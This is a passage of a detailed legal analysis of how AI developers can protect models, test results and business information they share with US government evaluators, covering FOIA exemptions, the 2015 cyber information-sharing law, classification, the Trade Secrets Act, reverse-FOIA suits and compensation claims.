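ONCD will have much more trouble with the second step, because of how Congress defined the two protected categories.

A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a cybersecurity threat. The law's examples include a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, a method of defeating a security control, and the harm from an incident. A defensive measure is an action, device, procedure or technique used on an information system or the data on it to detect, prevent or mitigate a threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes measures that break into or seriously damage other people's systems without their consent.

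The reason given in the index for withholding the 28 messages is that the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies gave ONCD "for national security purposes". A bank's name doesn't describe a vulnerability or a method of attack. The government's best argument is that the list is part of a defensive measure, because early access lets defenders use the model to find and repair flaws. That would read the law very broadly, since a list of an antivirus program's customers doesn't describe how the program works. The law also covers only sharing for a cybersecurity purpose, meaning the protection of an information system or its data, and "national security purposes" could include much more.

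The claim for the framework has an even more basic problem, because the law protects what someone shares *with* the federal government, and the government wrote the framework. ONCD could argue that some passages repeat threat information that companies provided when they commented on a draft. It could then black out those passages, but it would need another reason to withhold the rest. It could also call the framework a "procedure" that mitigates cyber threats, but a process for deciding who gets a new model isn't applied to an information system.

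A model is harder to classify. A company that installs one on a customer's network to find and fix vulnerabilities is supplying something much like a defensive measure. That argument is weaker when a developer gives the same model to evaluators to test how well it can attack, because nobody is using it to protect a system. Much of what evaluators test for, such as help with nerve agents, has no connection with cybersecurity. A developer would be unwise to assume that the 2015 law covers model weights.

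The 2015 law fits individual findings best. If a developer's model discovers a flaw in a web browser and the developer reports it to the government, the report is a clear example of a cyber threat indicator. The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse handles this kind of information, so the law suits the clearinghouse far better than it suits the framework.

Only some flaws in AI models clearly count as security vulnerabilities. An attack that lets an outsider take over an AI agent and read its user's email exploits one. A trick that gets a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen defeats a safeguard, but the law defines a security control as one that protects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the trick leaves the chatbot's servers as secure as before. A company could argue that the trick compromises the system's integrity by making it do something its owner forbids, but no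 court seems to have addressed the point. In either case, the exemption applies only if the company reports the flaw, because a flaw that government evaluators discover themselves has not been shared with the government.

### Limits on regulators and the law's expiry

Information that qualifies is exempt from FOIA. Sharing it doesn't waive trade secret protection, and a company can designate it as proprietary. Agencies may use it only for cybersecurity and a short list of other purposes, such as preventing a specific threat of death or prosecuting identity theft. No federal, state or local government may use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. But agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity may use it to inform their rules on information systems.

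This limit on regulators would help AI developers. On June 12, 2026, the export-control office gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the directive that took two of its models off the market, according to Protect Democracy. A developer that saw this may hesitate to tell the government about a flaw in its product. If the report counts as a cyber threat indicator, the 2015 law keeps regulators from basing a case on it, though they can still act on the same facts if they learn them another way.

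The law is temporary. It originally ran until September 30, 2025, then lapsed for about six weeks. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse since then. Congress later extended the law to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The bill became law on September 2, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026).

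In early December, congressional negotiators were discussing another stopgap that would last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. A new stopgap won't renew the 2015 law unless Congress includes the renewal, which the House left out of its own version in the summer.

The House has also passed a longer extension in Section 1706 of its annual defence bill, which would renew the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress in November to keep the section. The Senate had not begun debating its bill, because a vote to start failed in July. Defining AI in the law wouldn't by itself make a model or a customer list a cyber threat indicator.

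If the law lapses, information that companies shared before the lapse stays protected, because a clause in the law preserves the old rules for it. The withheld records all date from before December 11, so a lapse shouldn't affect the lawsuit. A company that reports a new vulnerability during a lapse would not get the guaranteed FOIA exemption, the limit on regulators or the law's protection from lawsuits over sharing. It would have to rely on Exemption 4 and its own agreement with the government. Congress could restore the protections retroactively, but a company can't count on that. It should record the date it shares each item and check that the law is in force that day.

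A lapse would hurt the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse most. According to the complaint, a senior official said when the White House launched it that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

### Exemption 5 and internal records

To withhold a record under Exemption 5, the government must show that it is a memorandum or letter within or between agencies and that a legal privilege would let the government keep it from an opponent in an ordinary lawsuit. ONCD claims three privileges. The deliberative-process privilege protects opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice. The presidential-communications privilege protects what the President and his close advisers send or receive while he makes decisions, and it can cover final documents too.

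The government's strongest claim is for withholding the draft executive order. Officials wrote it before the President decided, and it includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what the law allows. If officials expected outsiders to read such drafts, they might stop raising legal doubts in writing.

Protect Democracy's best reply is that the government itself identified the draft as the record of its legal authority. Agencies can't keep their working law secret by putting it in an internal memo, so if officials adopted the draft's legal reasoning as their settled position, they may have to release it. In a 2024 case described by the American Society of Access Professionals, a Washington judge held that the Office of Legal Counsel must disclose formal opinions that resolve disputes between agencies.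 The government had appealed that ruling, and comments on a draft are very different from a formal opinion.

The government will also need to do more than label a record a draft to withhold it. The Justice Department's *Citizens Resp. Ethics Wash. v. DOJ* (2024) summarises a decision in which the judge refused to accept the deliberative-process privilege for some drafts because the agency hadn't explained whether anyone adopted them or what role they played. But he read some of the emails himself and found them privileged despite the poor explanation. A vague index of withheld records may therefore only delay the court's decision on whether they must be disclosed.

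The framework is much harder to describe as deliberative because it was already final on August 3, according to CBS News, and the deliberative-process privilege does not cover final decisions. Defenders of the secrecy have pointed to the document's "evolving nature", according to The Daily Signal, but the current version of a rule is not a draft just because an agency can revise it later.

ONCD may do better with the presidential-communications privilege, because it can cover a final document. Agencies have used it for similar records. In *Council on American-Islamic Relations v. US Citizenship and Immigration Services*, for example, the Department of Homeland Security claimed it for an entire report required by a 2017 executive order. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed his own request for the framework and argues that ONCD and the agencies carrying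 it out have no executive privilege. His argument goes too far, because an agency can withhold a presidential communication in its files. But the government still has to show that the President or his close advisers used the framework to make a presidential decision. If the President had made his decision in June and left the agencies to carry it out, the privilege is hard to justify.

A 2013 ruling also helps Protect Democracy's case. A Washington judge ordered the release of an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had signed, because the government had distributed it widely and used it as policy. She thought the privilege shouldn't let a President govern by secret directives. If the framework is properly classified, the ruling would help much less.

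Whether the framework is still an internal record depends on what happened at the August 4 meeting. That day, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see its details, although Axios reported that three of them had commented on a draft. If officials handed out copies at the meeting, the government can hardly call the document internal. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) that letters between an agency and Indian tribes were not internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. AI companies also have their own interests in the rules for releasing their products. If officials only described the framework aloud, the government has a better argument that the document stayed internal.

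### Exemption 4 and the trusted partners

Exemption 4 is a more natural basis than the 2015 law for the government's claim that it can withhold the 28 messages. A customer list is ordinary commercial information that rivals could exploit, and the exemption can cover government emails that would reveal such a list.

Protect Democracy can answer that the messages record the government's choices. If a company proposed forty customers and officials approved twelve, the approved list would reveal part of what the company submitted, but it would also show how officials used their power. The public has an interest in knowing whether officials favoured anyone, though Exemption 4 doesn't let a judge weigh that interest. If a partner has announced its own access, its name is no longer secret and the government may have to release it. The government will also struggle to justify withholding all 46 pages,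 since it could black out the partners' names and release the dates, the senders and any general conditions.

### What classification adds and what it costs

Before 2011, agencies also used Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold almost any unclassified internal record that criminals could exploit. The Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps showing the danger zones around explosives at a naval base in Washington State. The Court held that Exemption 2 covers only personnel matters. It recognised that releasing the maps could be dangerous and suggested that the Navy consider classifying them or ask Congress for a new statute.

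AI test results can fall into the same gap. If government evaluators discover a working attack themselves, Exemption 4 and the 2015 law may not cover it, and their final account of it is too factual for Exemption 5. Classification would protect the attack however they found it. If the NSA took part in the tests, it could also rely on its own 1959 statute, which courts accept under Exemption 3 and which covers almost any information about the agency's activities.

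Classification also protects material against leaks and unauthorized access in ways that an MOU alone does not. Only cleared staff with a need to know can see the material, they must keep it on approved systems, and an employee who leaks it may go to prison.

The first drawback of classification is that a developer might give the government a model and not learn what the testers found, or learn it too late to fix the model before launch. The executive order lets the NSA director decide when to share classified assessments with developers, as Senator Budd's office pointed out in its letter. Even if the NSA shares the results, the company's engineers need clearances to read them. Clearances take months, and foreign citizens, who make up a large part of the AI workforce, generally can't get them.

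A company also can't show customers a classified result, even a good one. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that outside evaluations are meant to tell the public whether a developer's safety claims are accurate, and that a secret process can't do this. The argument is too broad, because evaluators also help companies fix flaws in private. But secrecy does hurt a company that hoped to advertise its cooperation.

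Finally, officials decide what to classify and can declassify it without the company's consent, although they would then have to consider Exemption 4. Classifying the government's copy of a document does not make the company's own copy secret, so the company must still guard its copy to keep its trade secret.

### The exemptions in the running example

Suppose the rival again asks NIST for every record about the tests, and NIST looks beyond Exemption 4.

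Exemption 5 offers little protection for the saved conversations with the model, because prompts and answers are raw facts, not advice. If one answer describes an unknown flaw in a popular web browser, the company could report the flaw separately under the 2015 law. NIST would then have a firm basis for withholding the report and a good argument for blacking out the same details in the saved conversation.

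Part of the classifier description is arguably a defensive measure. The pages on how the classifier stops people from using the model to write malware describe a technique against cyber threats, though a requester could object that the technique protects other people's systems and not the company's. The pages on biological weapons don't qualify. The company should put the cyber material in a separate document, with a cover note stating that it is sharing the document under the 2015 law for a cybersecurity purpose and considers it proprietary. This takes very little work and may give the material a second layer of protection on top of Exemption 4.

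None of these exemptions suits the release date. The date doesn't describe a threat, and it isn't part of the government's own deliberations because the company supplied it. Officials might classify it if it would reveal the schedule of a classified test, but otherwise the company can rely only on Exemption 4.

NIST can probably withhold early drafts of the test report under Exemption 5, especially passages where evaluators debate how serious a weakness is. The exemption probably doesn't cover the final findings. If a company insists on reviewing the whole draft, a requester can argue that the draft is no longer internal and so isn't exempt. The company can reduce this risk by asking to see only the passages that draw on its own documents.

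If the NSA classifies the account of the successful attack, the rival won't get it, no matter how the evaluators found the weakness. But the engineers who maintain the classifier may not get it either. Before the tests begin, the company should negotiate a promise that evaluators will give its staff an unclassified description of any flaw, with enough detail for them to fix it. It should also have at least one engineer apply for a security clearance before then.

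## The Trade Secrets Act and suits to block disclosure

FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to. Under Exemption 4 alone, a NIST official could release a company's classifier description if they thought the public ought to see it. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, removes most of that freedom by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authorisation. Prosecutors seldom use the Act and companies can't sue under it, but a company can rely on it when asking a judge to stop a planned release.

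### What the Act forbids

The Act applies to federal officers and employees. Its full text appears in TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a Syracuse University project that tracks federal law enforcement. Congress has since added three small groups: certain Justice Department antitrust agents, people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and company employees assigned to an agency under a technology exchange programme.

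The information must relate to a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or apparatus, or to details such as its profits and sources of income. The employee must have learned it through official duties, from a record filed with the agency, or through an examination or investigation. The D.C. Circuit has said the Act covers "practically any commercial or financial data collected by any federal employee from any source". That includes the classifier description and the release date in the running example. On its wording alone, the Act also covers the evaluators' own findings, because testing a model is a kind of examination.

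An employee can break the law by disclosing the information in any form, including a report, an email or a conversation, even without profiting or meaning any harm. However, prosecutors must prove that the employee knew that a law, a regulation or official agency policy forbade the disclosure, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived part of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. That part relies on a 1989 appeals court decision. The Act doesn't require a company to mark anything, but marking a page makes it much harder for an evaluator to claim ignorance.

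An offender faces up to a year in prison, a fine, or both, and must lose their federal job. The maximum fine was $1,000 until 1996, when Congress replaced it with the general federal scale, which normally allows up to $100,000 for an offence of this grade. The company gets none of the fine. Losing the job may worry a career scientist more than the fine, but it is unlikely to deter an evaluator who already plans to leave for a rival.

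The Trade Secrets Act may not cover an evaluator who discloses a secret after leaving the government. It punishes someone who discloses a secret while "being an officer or employee", which most naturally means a current one.

### Contractors, visitors and foreign partners

The Act probably doesn't cover contractors, except perhaps those working for the housing finance regulator. It covers people "acting on behalf of" that regulator but uses those words for no other agency, and courts tend to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

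Whether the Trade Secrets Act covers a visiting expert depends on the expert's formal status. It applies to a professor whom NIST appoints as a temporary employee. It also applies to staff whom NIST borrows from a university or nonprofit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, because that law treats them as federal employees for this purpose. A guest researcher who stays on a university's payroll and has neither status is probably not covered, even if he or she reads the same documents as the evaluators.

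The Act doesn't reach the staff of the British institute that has tested models jointly with the American centre. Any duty of secrecy they have must come from British law or from an agreement. An American evaluator needs legal authority to send them a company's secrets, because sharing a secret with a foreign partner is still a disclosure. The company's written consent would make a prosecution very unlikely.

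Some of these people could face charges under 18 U.S.C. 1832, the law against stealing trade secrets, which applies to anyone and carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person meant to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit and knew the owner would be harmed. A former evaluator who sells a classifier design to a rival could fit that description, but one who gives it to a journalist might not. A company should therefore ask who will see its material, which of them are federal employees, and whether everyone else has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

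### The enforcement record

Prosecutions under the Act are rare. TRAC counts two in fiscal year 2026 and has no conviction report for that year, so it is unclear whether either succeeded. Neither case necessarily involved a company's technology, since the Act also protects information such as income figures.

Two prosecutions in a workforce of millions suggest that an employee who leaks has little reason to fear this charge. But the count is weak evidence of how often employees leak, because agencies may dismiss leakers without involving prosecutors, or never identify them. Prosecutors may also prefer statutes with heavier penalties, such as those against stealing government property or passing on defence information.

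The Justice Department has also narrowed the Act's use through policy. According to its archived manual, prosecutors should not charge an official under section 1905 for releasing business information in a good-faith attempt to comply with FOIA. This is sensible, because a records officer who misjudges a difficult exemption shouldn't have to fear prison, but it means a company can't count on the criminal law to make that officer more careful. The policy doesn't protect an evaluator who leaks information.

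### Chrysler v. Brown

In May 1975 the Defense Logistics Agency told the carmaker Chrysler that outsiders had requested two documents about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware: the company's affirmative action plan and a government investigation report that Chrysler had never seen. Labor Department regulations allowed officials to release such records when disclosure served the public interest, even if a FOIA exemption covered them. Chrysler sued on the day the agency planned to release the documents, and a judge temporarily blocked the release.

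The Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) still governs suits to block disclosure. The Court held that FOIA gives a company no right to stop a release, because its exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. It also held that a company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, since nothing in that criminal statute suggests that Congress meant to create a civil claim.

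Chrysler could still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies' decisions. That law lets a court set aside a decision that is "not in accordance with law", which includes a decision to release records in violation of the Trade Secrets Act. The justices sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the Trade Secrets Act covered these documents.

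The government had argued that the Act was only an "anti-leak" statute and didn't bind the heads of agencies. The justices disagreed, partly because an agency head could then make any disclosure lawful by approving it. They also noted that Congress had formed the Act in 1948 by combining three older laws, on tax officials, the Tariff Commission and the Commerce Department, and that two of those laws expressly applied to senior officials.

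The decision also explains when a disclosure is "authorized by law". A regulation can authorize one only if it affects people's rights, rests on power that Congress gave the agency, and has gone through the required procedure, which normally means publishing a proposal and inviting comments. The Labor Department's regulations failed both because the statutes behind them did not concern the release of business secrets and because the department had not asked for comments before putting the regulations into effect.

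Under these requirements, neither a memo from the head of the Commerce Department centre nor an executive order without a statutory basis could authorise officials to reveal a company's secrets. NIST could propose a regulation, but it would need a statute that can be read to allow such disclosures, and developers would see the proposal before it took effect.

### The overlap with Exemption 4

The Supreme Court left open how far the Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 cover the same information. In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), an insurance company tried to stop the Labor Department from releasing figures on its hiring and promotion of women and minorities. The D.C. Circuit held that the Act is "at least coextensive" with Exemption 4, according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1987).

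This overlap turns an agency's choice to withhold into a duty. If Exemption 4 covers a document, FOIA doesn't require its release and so can't authorize it. The Trade Secrets Act covers the same document and forbids releasing it without legal authority, so the agency must withhold it unless another statute or a valid regulation allows disclosure. The Department of Justice's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) had already told agencies that the Act prohibits the disclosures that Exemption 4 only allows them to refuse. The D.C. Circuit relied on *CNA* again in 2004, in a dispute over the prices in an Air Force contract.

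If no FOIA exemption applies, the Trade Secrets Act doesn't bar disclosure, because FOIA requires the release and is itself a law that authorises it. The D.C. Circuit also held in *CNA* that the Trade Secrets Act is too general to count as an Exemption 3 statute, so an agency can't use the Act to withhold information that Exemption 4 doesn't cover.

The insurance company lost. It had predicted that disclosure would upset its employees and bring unfair publicity, but the court didn't consider either a competitive harm. *Argus Leader* later ended the competitive harm test for Exemption 4. If the Trade Secrets Act still covers everything that Exemption 4 does, that decision also expanded what federal employees must keep secret, although Congress never amended the Act.

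The overlap might even help an agency avoid the 2016 foreseeable-harm rule, which doesn't apply when a law prohibits disclosure. The government can argue that the Trade Secrets Act is such a law. A requester can reply that this would excuse agencies from showing harm in every Exemption 4 case, so the rule would have no effect there. That reply is strong and fits better with the rulings in Washington and New York that require agencies to show commercial harm.

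*CNA* leaves some doubt about whether the Act protects secrets that evaluators discover for themselves. The Act's wording covers what an agency learns through an examination, but Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from outside the government. The holding that the Act is "at least coextensive" with the exemption leaves room for the Act to reach further. However, according to the Justice Department's summary, the court also concluded that the Act is neither broader nor narrower than the exemption. The Act's scope doesn't matter if a rival requests the evaluators' findings and no exemption covers them, because FOIA then requires their release. It would matter if an evaluator leaked the findings and argued in court that the Act had never protected them.

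### From marking to lawsuit

Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, requires agencies to warn companies before releasing their confidential business information under FOIA. The Commerce Department carries out the order through its own regulation, 15 C.F.R. 4.9, whose text is in eCFR's *Confidential commercial information*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The process has five steps:

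1. The company marks the parts of its submission that it considers exempt, either when it hands them over or within a reasonable time afterwards. The marking expires after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period.
2. When someone requests the material, the department sends the company prompt written notice. It must do so if the company marked the material in good faith, or if officials have reason to believe that Exemption 4 may cover it.
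3. The company has seven working days from receiving the notice to object in writing. A FOIA officer can extend this to ten. The company must identify each passage it wants withheld and explain why the exemption covers it.
4. The department considers the objection and decides. If it still plans to release anything, it must tell the company why it rejected the objection and describe what it will release.
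5. The department can release the material seven working days after the company receives that decision, or ten if it granted an extension. The company has to get a court order before then.

The objection deadline is short for a company whose lawyers, engineers and product managers all need to read the document. If the company misses the deadline, the department treats it as having no objection. The objection itself may be subject to FOIA requests, so the company should explain why a passage is secret without revealing more of the secret.

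The department doesn't have to send a notice if it has already decided to withhold the material. In that case, the company may not learn of the request until the requester sues, when the department must promptly notify the company. The company can ask to join the case, as the grocers' trade group did in *Argus Leader*.

Deadlines may differ at the other agencies that take part in testing. In March, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which sent the messages about trusted partners, proposed its first FOIA regulations in the Federal Register (2026). The proposal would give companies a "reasonable time" to object instead of a fixed number of days. It would also let the office release unmarked material, such as a customer list, without notifying the company, unless officials had substantial reason to expect competitive harm. A developer that deals with several agencies should therefore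 mark everything it sends them.

### The classifier description in the running example

Suppose the rival asks NIST for the ten-page classifier description, and NIST believes that three of its pages only repeat what the company has already published. The company receives NIST's notice on Monday, March 1, 2027, and must object by Wednesday, March 10.

The company should treat the objection as its whole case, because a judge will normally look only at the record NIST had when it made its decision. The Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA*, a chapter of its FOIA guide, cites several cases in which judges refused to consider sworn statements that companies produced only after they sued. The company should therefore send NIST everything useful by March 10:

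- a sworn statement from an engineer on who can open the description and how the company controls copies
- the MOU's promise of confidentiality
- a comparison of the three pages with the company's public statements, passage by passage
- an explanation of what a rival could do with the details that remain secret

Suppose the company receives a letter from NIST on Monday, March 22, rejecting its objection. NIST could release the pages on March 31, so the company files its reverse-FOIA suit before then and asks for a temporary order, as Chrysler did. It argues that Exemption 4 covers the pages, that the Trade Secrets Act therefore forbids their release, and that NIST's decision is unlawful. If the company had shared the description under a CRADA, it could also cite the CRADA statute's confidentiality rule, which prohibits disclosure more directly.

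The company has to prove that NIST should withhold the pages, and the judge will defer to the agency on many points. If the company predicts that a rival could copy the classifier and NIST reasonably predicts that the rival could not, NIST wins. Under one decision that the Department of Justice quotes, it "is enough that the agency's position is as plausible as the contesting party's position".

When a company sues to stop NIST from releasing a document, the judge mainly asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and avoided a clear error, rather than deciding afresh whether the exemption applies, as a judge would if a requester sued NIST for withholding it. A company could therefore lose a suit over a document that a judge would have let NIST withhold.

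The company still has a decent chance in this example, because the dispute is over whether the information is already public. The D.C. Circuit held in 1989 that the party claiming information is public must prove it for the particular document, and here that party is NIST. If NIST merely pointed to a blog post and ignored the engineer's comparison, the judge might send the decision back for a better explanation. In 1992 a Washington judge went further and permanently barred NASA from releasing information about a McDonnell Douglas contract, because NASA had dismissed the company's evidence without offering any of its own.

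Most of the cases in the Justice Department's chapter predate *Argus Leader*, and many concern the competitive-harm test. The company's task may now be easier, since how it handles a document is easier to prove than what a rival would do with it. Deference to the agency will also matter less in disputes about what the law means. But judges are still reluctant to disturb an agency's factual findings, including whether a company kept something private.

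Timing can also decide the case. The company can't sue when it gets the first notice, because NIST hasn't yet made a final decision. If the rival withdraws its request, the court will dismiss the suit, and someone else can file the same request later. If NIST releases the pages by mistake, the suit can no longer keep them secret.

The same procedure works for the release date, although the launch may come before the judge rules. It works less well for the test report. NIST must notify the company when someone requests passages that may contain the company's information, but it may see no reason to consult the company about findings made by NIST's own staff.

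### Disclosures without notice

The Commerce Department's notice rule applies only when someone files a FOIA request or an administrative appeal. If the centre resumed publishing its assessments and decided to include part of the classifier description, the rule wouldn't require it to warn the company. The Trade Secrets Act would still forbid the publication, and the company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which also covers releases no one requested. But the company would have to learn of the plan in time to block publication, which is another reason to negotiate a right to review reports beforehand.

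A company has even less opportunity to block a leak in court. If an evaluator emails the classifier description to a friend at a rival firm, the agency has made no decision that a court could review, and an order barring NIST from further disclosure wouldn't get the document back. The company can sue the rival under ordinary trade secret law if the rival knew or should have known where the description came from.

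The evaluator has probably committed a crime under section 1905. He is a federal employee, he got the description through his work, and he knew from the markings on every page that it was confidential. The company can report him to the department's inspector general or the FBI and give them its access logs, but it can't force anyone to prosecute. If he had been a guest researcher, or had waited until he left the government to disclose it, prosecutors would probably need a different statute.

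## Compensation when the government discloses a secret

Once a secret is public, a court can't restore it, so the company can only ask the government for money. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States for money unless Congress has consented by statute. Congress has consented to claims for breach of contract, taking of property and some torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), with different conditions for each.

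| Claim | Where the company sues | Deadline | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Court of Federal Claims | Six years | The loss the breach caused, normally without interest |
| Taking of property | Court of Federal Claims | Six years | The value of the property, with interest |
| Tort | Federal district court, after a written claim to the agency | Two years to file the claim with the agency | The actual loss, but no punitive damages |
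| Trade secret statutes | No clear consent to sue the United States | None | Probably nothing from the government |

The Court of Federal Claims specialises in money claims against the government. It can't hear a claim if a suit against the United States over the same facts is already pending in another court, so a company has to choose its court carefully.

### Breach of contract

The best precedent for an AI company involves a conveyor that the Air Force used to assemble bombs. The Air Force had designed it for 500-pound bombs, and it did not work well with guided bombs that weighed at least 2,800 pounds. In 2000 Spectrum Sciences and Software, a Florida company, began improving the conveyor at its own expense. Spectrum's engineer worked out that the existing frame could carry 6,000 pounds with a modified crossbeam, and the company also improved the hoist, brakes and lighting. That October,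 Spectrum signed a CRADA with the Air Force to refine and test the improvements.

The Air Force could share Spectrum's proprietary information only with people who needed it for the project, and only under written confidentiality agreements. In late 2002, it decided to hold a competition for a new conveyor, and it put staff from the joint project on the purchasing team. They used Spectrum's pictures and test results to brief their colleagues. The engineer who wrote the specifications repeatedly consulted Spectrum's work, although his supervisor had told him not to.

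In April 2003 the Air Force sent draft specifications to Spectrum's competitors. The draft revealed that a redesigned version of the old conveyor could handle the heavier bombs, along with details as small as the position of the electrical sockets. The Air Force removed some of this information after Spectrum complained, but its officials had already gone through the draft page by page with other bidders. One of those bidders, D&D Machinery, won the contract.

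In *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008), Judge Allegra held that the Air Force had repeatedly breached the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The Air Force had never collected the confidentiality agreements, and many of the employees who released the information apparently didn't know what the CRADA required. Spectrum had marked nearly all its drawings and stencilled its prototypes, so the government could hardly claim its officials didn't know the information was proprietary.

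A company that proves a breach must still prove its loss. The government must have been able to foresee that kind of loss when it signed, the breach must have been a substantial cause, and the company must show the amount with reasonable certainty. After a second trial, Allegra (2011), in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States*, treated the information as an asset that the Air Force had destroyed. He asked what a willing buyer would have paid for it in January 2003, around the time of the breach:

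1. The Air Force was then planning to buy 162 conveyors over eight years. The judge used that forecast instead of the 71 units that the government's expert counted from later orders and a prototype.
2. Spectrum had offered to sell conveyors for $128,206 each, which made the expected revenue about $20.8 million.
3. The judge assumed a 15% profit, or about $3.1 million. Spectrum wanted 20% but had no records from the time to support it.
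4. He subtracted a charge for profit that came from Spectrum's other assets.
5. He discounted the remainder by 17% a year, because a buyer would have had to wait for the money and might never have received it.

The result was $1,211,754. Spectrum's expert had calculated $1,721,373 and the government's expert $477,008.

This method spared Spectrum from having to prove that it would have won the contract. But Spectrum received the 2003 value of its information in 2011, and federal law allows interest on a contract claim only if the contract or a statute provides for it.

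The CRADA also made Spectrum responsible for its own costs, even if the Air Force broke the agreement. Spectrum had spent over $1 million on development and couldn't recover that money directly, although the clause didn't bar other damages. An AI company should check for a similar clause before it signs an agreement. The judge also noted that a court won't order the government to perform a contract. An attempt to block a planned release therefore has to rest on a statute, as a reverse-FOIA suit does.

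A company can prove a breach and still get no damages. D'Andrea Brothers had a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the Army on nutritional bars. In *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* (2013), Judge Firestone found that the government had breached its implied duty of good faith, but that the company would have lost the money even without the breach. The company recovered only its court costs.

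A company may also lose part of its case by mishandling evidence about its secrets. In *Demodulation, Inc. v. United States*, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims dismissed all the company's trade secret claims because its lawyer had willfully violated orders to exchange evidence. The company's claim for breach of a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) survived that dismissal because it didn't depend only on trade secrets.

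### Taking of property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A company seeking compensation under it must show that it owned the secret, that it reasonably expected the government to protect the secret, and that officials destroyed the secret's value through an authorised act.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data in order to register its pesticides. The justices accepted that trade secrets in the data were property, but whether disclosure would be a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted them:

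- **Before October 22, 1972.** The pesticide statute contained no rule on confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and disclosure would not be a taking.
- **From October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978.** The statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the EPA from disclosing them. Disclosure would be a taking.
- **After September 30, 1978.** An amended statute warned companies that the EPA could disclose much of the data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for the right to sell its products, so disclosure would not be a taking.

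Monsanto argued that the Trade Secrets Act had protected it even in the first period. The Court disagreed, because a statute that punishes federal employees for unauthorised disclosure "is not a guarantee of confidentiality" to the company, which would have needed an express promise. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point and would have treated public disclosure of the earliest data as a taking.

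An AI company that shares a document without an express promise of confidentiality is in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972. Unlike Monsanto, it can argue that it didn't trade its secrets for a federal licence, because it doesn't need one to sell its model. The government could reply that the company received free testing in return.

A drug company's lawsuit shows how hard it is to win a takings claim even when an agency has a duty of confidentiality. Vanda Pharmaceuticals alleged that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had revealed the company's secrets, including how fast its tablets should dissolve, to makers of generic copies. In *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Bonilla (2024) let the takings claim proceed and described it as a new question, whether the disclosure was "intentional or inadvertent".

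Vanda lost in January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the court reasoned that the FDA had proposed the dissolution rates itself, so it couldn't have taken them from Vanda. The other information was already in a patent application Vanda had published. An appeal was still pending in late November 2026.

If that reasoning survives the appeal, a developer will struggle to claim compensation for findings that evaluators made themselves. Disclosing a working attack on the classifier may harm the company more than disclosing the ten-page description, but the government would have generated the attack. A company also cannot claim compensation for design details it has already described in a blog post.

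A takings claim also requires an authorised act. An evaluator who sells the classifier description to a rival is committing a crime rather than using government power, so a takings claim over the sale would probably fail. Accidental disclosures are less clear, since an employee may have authority to post documents on NIST's website but not to post this one. Courts usually treat accidental damage as a tort, because a taking normally involves something the government meant to do or should have expected.

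### Tort

Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the United States is liable for an employee's wrong in much the same way as a private employer. The company must show that the employee was acting within the scope of the job, that the conduct was a wrong under the law of the state where it happened, and that it caused a loss. Maryland law would usually apply to a mistake at NIST's main campus.

In August 2000, the FDA approved a thyroid drug made by Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals. The next day it posted the company's manufacturing secrets on its website, including the order in which it mixed the ingredients. The company noticed in December, and the FDA didn't remove the last of the information until late January. Jerome Stevens sought more than $1.3 billion in compensation.

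Judge Rogers (2005), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*, revived the tort claims that a district judge had dismissed. The government had relied on two exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act, one of which protects officials' policy choices. Both sides appeared to accept that that exception didn't cover the disclosure itself, because the Trade Secrets Act and other laws left the FDA no choice about keeping the secrets. The Trade Secrets Act can therefore help a company sue the government in tort.

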